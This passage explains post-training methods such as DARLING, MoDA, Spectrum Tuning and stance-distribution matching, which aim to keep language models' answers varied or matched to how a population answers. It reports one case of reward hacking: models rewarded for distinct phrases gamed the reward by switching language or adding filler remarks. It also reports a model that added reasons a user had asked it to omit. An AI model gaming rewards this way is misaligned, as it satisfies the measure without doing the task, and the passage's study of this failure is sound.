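In one test, models had to generate a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time, and distinct values made up 24% of its valid answers on average. Ordinary DPO on fresh samples lowered this share to 9%, while the diverse version of DPO raised it to 54%. When the models listed five words for a story, the diverse version gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, with 6.4% lower quality.

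This method favours acceptable replies that are rare, whether or not any group of people holds the views they express. If all three allocations pass the quality threshold and the model seldom recommends 90%, the pairs will tend to favour 90%. Drawing fresh samples during training limits this, because an answer no longer counts as rare once it becomes common. A fixed set of pairs does not specify how common the answer should become.

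Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, instead changed the objective. The KL penalty's two effects, favouring variety and keeping the text fluent, normally share a single λ. The researchers gave each effect its own weight:

expected r(x, y) + α · H(π) − λ · H(π, π_ref).

Here H(π) is the model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) is large when the model writes text that the starting model would find unlikely. The optimum is

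π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to λ gives ordinary RLHF. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often. With α = λ = 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer with a probability of 99.9999%. Raising α to 1 lowers that to exactly 80%, and λ can stay at 0.1 to keep the text fluent. The preference matching of Xiao and colleagues is the special case with α = 1 and λ = 0.

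With three or more answers, α = 1 does not always reproduce the split in people's first choices. For the investors who split 40/25/35, training on the fitted rewards from equal starting probabilities gives about 29/45/25. The compromise still gets the largest share, but its 45% is far below the 98.5% it receives under ordinary RLHF at λ = 0.1.

Raising α works like raising a temperature applied to whole replies instead of single tokens, which produces less nonsense than raising the token temperature. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the new objective gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at higher sampling temperatures, on all nine combinations of measures. Given 128 attempts at hard school mathematics problems, it beat DPO by 10%. DPO was best on easy and medium problems, and quality fell at high values of α. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy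 ratings are one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, much of it probably by chance, and a model that reproduces all of this disagreement also learns the raters' mistakes.

### Rewarding variety during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, so the reward for one reply can depend on the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used this in a method called DARLING. A classifier decides which replies mean the same thing, and the reward becomes

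quality × (share of the other replies that differ in meaning).

Suppose six of eight replies recommend 50%, one recommends 10% and one recommends 90%, and all have a quality of 1. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven replies, so it gets a reward of 0.29, while the two rare replies each get 1. An unusual reply with a quality of 0.1 would get at most 0.1, so a reply can't get a high reward just by being different.

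Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING raised both variety and quality:

| Model | Distinct replies per prompt | Win rate on everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Diverse preference optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO (31.1% against 33.9%), though the margins of error overlap. The method also depends on measuring differences in meaning. When Li and colleagues rewarded distinct phrases instead, models working on mathematics problems earned the reward by switching language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

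One of their examples is close to a real decision. A user shopping for a leather wallet asks for one shop to try first, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it added a paragraph of reasons each time, which the user had asked it to leave out.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reply's reward by how often its answer occurs in the group. If six of eight samples give answer A, two give answer B, and both are correct, each A earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B earns 1/0.25, or 4. The two answers then receive the same total reward, which removes the advantage that common answers otherwise have during learning. In theory, training settles at

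π(y) = r(y) / Σ r(y′),

so equally good answers become equally common, wherever they started. The method found 90% of the valid answers to a spatial puzzle, compared with 32% for ordinary GRPO, and 61% compared with 10% on a logic task.

Making an answer's probability proportional to its reward makes sense only if the rewards have a meaningful zero. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 give a 67/33 split, but adding 9 to both changes it to 51/49. Scores fitted to human comparisons have no natural zero, so this formula suits checkable answers better than matters of taste. The frequencies are also noisy in small groups. On the causal puzzles, the recovery rate was 18% with groups of four samples and 44% in the best setting with groups of 16. The researchers add that the method does not directly apply to algorithms such as PPO that learn from estimated values.

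*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares some of these approaches on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and introduces another, MoDA. In MoDA training, the model answers each prompt six times under instructions such as "You are role 3". Each reply earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality clears a threshold based on the original model's replies to that prompt. The table gives the average cosine distance between replies on four open-ended tasks and accuracy on seven general tests.

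| Model | Distance between replies | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original training data | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, same data as MoDA | 0.31 | 57.9% |
| Diverse preference optimization | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.42 | 73.2% |

The MoDA model named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, compared with 18 for the original. A user who wants one ordinary answer can leave out the role, so the variety need not affect the default. The gains had clearer drawbacks when the models wrote out their reasoning. Distance rose from 0.17 to 0.70, but quality on one creative test fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 84%. The roles also have no connection to real groups of people, so six different replies may not reflect views that anyone holds.

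### Matching a population

To match how often people give each answer, a model needs data on what people answer. Spectrum Tuning, by Sorensen and colleagues, is a form of SFT on such data:

1. The algorithm picks a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and writes out a description followed by that person's questions and answers in random order.
2. The model predicts each answer from everything before it, and only the answers count towards the loss.
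3. In a fifth of cases the algorithm leaves out the description. The first answer then doesn't count, because nothing has yet shown the model what the task is.
4. Training stops after one pass through about 39,000 such sequences.

The model best predicts a person's first answer by matching the distribution of answers across the whole population. It best predicts later answers by updating on what that person has already said. The same loss therefore trains both distributional match and steerability by examples.

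The researchers tested three model families on datasets they had kept out of training. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q),

which is zero for identical distributions. The results for Gemma 3 12B were typical:

| Held-out questions | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
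| Opinion surveys from many countries | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Political opinions on a seven-point scale | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |

Spectrum Tuning matched people better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about as well in 10 and worse in one. It also put over 90% of its probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for base models. When the models predicted individuals' multiple-choice answers from examples, its loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was usually about the same. The gain was therefore mainly in how well its probabilities fitted people's answers.

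The average divergence after Spectrum Tuning was 0.069 whether the researchers started from base models or instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models without Spectrum Tuning had an average divergence of 0.228. Ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed what a model needs to match a population, since a modest amount of further training restored that ability. Recovery was slightly less complete for steering by examples, where the loss was 8% higher when training started from instruction-tuned models than from base models.

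The training data mattered as well as the format. Models trained on varied human answers had a divergence of 0.086, compared with 0.111 for models trained on the same number of sequences about general skills. Spectrum-tuned models were weaker assistants than the instruction-tuned versions. They scored lower on general tests, at about the level of base models, and often ignored requests such as "in five words".

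### Models built around choices

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues tested it on SimBench, the benchmark in which models predict how groups of people answer. It scored 8.54, better than its base model's 1.2 but only about half the 16.56 of the general instruction-tuned version.

Learning to predict choices in laboratory tasks therefore transferred only partly to surveys and moral dilemmas. Predicting one participant's next move from earlier moves is a different task from estimating how a population splits. General tuning also helps by letting a model state percentages directly. The comparison shows that human data doesn't guarantee a better match, but it doesn't show that such data is useless. Spectrum Tuning also used human data, with a wider range of answers.

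Decision models are a new kind of system that takes a description of a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. In November 2026, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona compared 10 of them with eight language models in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*. The study's strongest results come from four "frontier" decision models, which lead on general decision benchmarks.

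The first test asked how 1,000 US households would change their spending if their future earnings rose or fell by 10%. All four frontier models were closer to the households' answers than every language model. Most language models did worse than assigning equal probability to all seven options, with KL divergences of 1.22 to 2.47 compared with 0.66. In economic games, including one that measures risk attitude, the frontier models matched the spread of human play significantly better in 79 of 80 comparisons, but the language models more often gave the typical human answer.

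In the last test, applicants for a real job had chosen between a standard version and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the frontier models' choices shifted gradually, as people's did. The language models switched abruptly between the two versions, as a single applicant with a fixed price for flexibility would.

It is unclear from these results whether training on human choices produced the better match, because developers have published little about how they train decision models. The form of the answer may matter more, since the decision models reported probabilities while the language models gave one answer at a time. It would be fairer to compare the decision models' probabilities with percentages stated by the language models. Either way, decision models have an advantage in cost and speed, and were roughly ten times faster than the fastest language model.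 They suit simulations better than advice because they can choose an investment but cannot explain the choice.

### Setting the mix directly

The stance-distribution matching of Dierking and colleagues lets the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Let p(s) be the probability that the model's reply to a prompt expresses perspective s, and let q(s) be the target. Training maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to

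KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε,

where ε sets how far the mix may stray. In practice, a penalty of κ · KL(p ‖ q) replaces the strict limit. If p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce, the best mix is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − w) · q(s)^w, with w = κ/(κ + λ).

This is a geometric interpolation between the distribution RLHF would produce and the developer's target. Suppose RLHF would give cautious advice 98% of the time and bold advice 2%, and the target is 60/40. The odds of cautious advice are then 49 to 1 under RLHF and 1.5 to 1 in the target. With κ = λ, w is one half and the new odds are √(49 × 1.5), or about 8.6 to 1, a 90/10 split. With κ nine times as large as λ, w is 0.9 and the split is 68/32.

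Only the frequencies of the perspectives change. Among the bold replies, the ones that RLHF favoured remain the most likely, so the model can still learn to give bold advice well. A perspective in the target keeps some probability however small λ becomes, though that probability may be low. If the best cautious reply has a reward 0.5 higher than the best bold one, the probability of bold advice is about 20% with κ = 0.5 and under 0.5% with κ = 0.1.

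The working version uses two AI judges. One identifies which prompts involve the chosen value, and the other rates each reply on a scale between the value's two poles. Because estimating the mix for every prompt would take many samples, the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts. The drawback is that a model can meet the target without varying its answer to any question. For example, a model matches a 60/40 target if it always gives cautious advice on six questions and always gives bold advice on four others.

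The method has so far had only a preliminary test, in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each, training rewarded one side of a cultural value while the method tried to hold a different value to a set mix. The model came to favour the rewarded side, and its mix on the other value moved closer to the target. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability, which they restored separately by training models to recognise both sides.

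Survey data can supply the target mix of answers for a simulation. Choosing a target for an adviser is harder, because a national survey, the adviser's own customers and an even split could all give different targets, and an even split gives a view held by 2% of people the same weight as one held by 98%. Someone must also decide which questions are matters of perspective, since a 60/40 target on a factual question would make the model wrong much of the time. Developers have no special authority to decide these points. But RLHF also produces a mix, set by the raters, the starting model and λ, and nobody has to defend it. An explicit target can at least be published and disputed. It should apply only until a user makes a preference known, because a cautious investor gains nothing from bold advice 40% of the time.

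### Comparing the methods

The gains below come from different models and tests, so their sizes are not comparable. Developers who know which ratings belong together can also use group-aware rewards, which divide raters by their preferences.

| Method | Aim | Data needed | Measured gain | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Several good answers | Ordinary SFT examples | 82.5% of programs solved in 100 attempts, up from 75.5% | Flattens the mix in the data |
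| Diverse preference optimization | Several good answers | Reward model and a measure of rarity | 74.6% more variety than DPO on story words | 6.4% lower quality |
| Separate entropy weight | Several good answers, or the raters' split | Preference pairs | 10% better than DPO on hard mathematics, 128 attempts | Quality falls at high α |
| DARLING | Several good answers | Reward and a classifier of meaning | 5.5 distinct replies, against 2.1 for GRPO | Slightly lower score on hard prompts |
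| Inverse probability scaling | Answers in proportion to reward | Reward and countable answers | 90% of valid answers found, against 32% | Noisy estimates in small groups |
| MoDA | Variety on request | Reward model and a measure of meaning | Distance between replies 0.42, up from 0.16 | Lower quality in some tests |
| Spectrum Tuning | Match a population or person | Many people's answers to many tasks | Closer to people than base models in 10 of 21 tests, worse in one | Weaker assistant |
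| Centaur | Predict human choices | Psychology experiments | SimBench score of 8.5, up from 1.2 | Below general tuning, at 16.6 |
| Decision models | Probabilities for listed options | Little published | Closer to human spread in 79 of 80 game comparisons | Miss the typical answer more often; no written replies |
| Stance-distribution matching | A mix the developer sets | A target and two AI judges | Closer to the target in two settings | Pooling can hide narrow answers |

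### Does moral reasoning need these methods?

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that ordinary reward maximisation matched or beat a distribution-matching method on moral reasoning. Distribution matching tries to give each answer a probability that reflects its reward, instead of concentrating on the best answer. It seems suited to moral questions because they often have several defensible answers. If reward maximisation does as well, though, a developer who wants sound moral reasoning can avoid the extra classifiers, targets and tuning.

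A reward based on a rubric for good reasoning may not detect whether a model still expresses several views. For example, if someone is deciding whether to leave a job to care for a parent, a rubric might give points for weighing both people's interests, considering alternatives and offering practical advice. A reply that recommends leaving and one that recommends paid care could each earn nine points out of ten. A model that always recommends paid care would then have the same average score as one that recommends each option half the time.

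If the replies in favour of leaving earn only eight points, the model that has dropped them scores 9 and the model that still gives them scores 8.5. A method that maximises the reward should usually score higher on it than a diversity method, unless variety during training leads to better replies. The finding is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to reason well about moral questions without a diversity method, but weak evidence that the model still represents people who would put family before themselves.

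Rubric points for discussing several perspectives would encourage Overton pluralism, but the final recommendation could still be the same every time.

Distribution-matching methods do not always produce variety, so the choice of method matters. FlowRL, one such method, found fewer valid answers than ordinary GRPO on two of three reasoning tasks in tests by Sinha and colleagues. If a distribution-matching method has itself collapsed to a narrow range of answers, a tie with it would provide little evidence about whether variety is useful.

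A direct test would sample many replies to each dilemma, count how often they recommend each action, and compare those counts with people's choices. It would also tell the model to put family first, then to put itself first, and check whether the recommendation changes. On dilemmas that divide people, the counts would show whether training had improved the reasoning behind several views or only behind the one the model still recommends.
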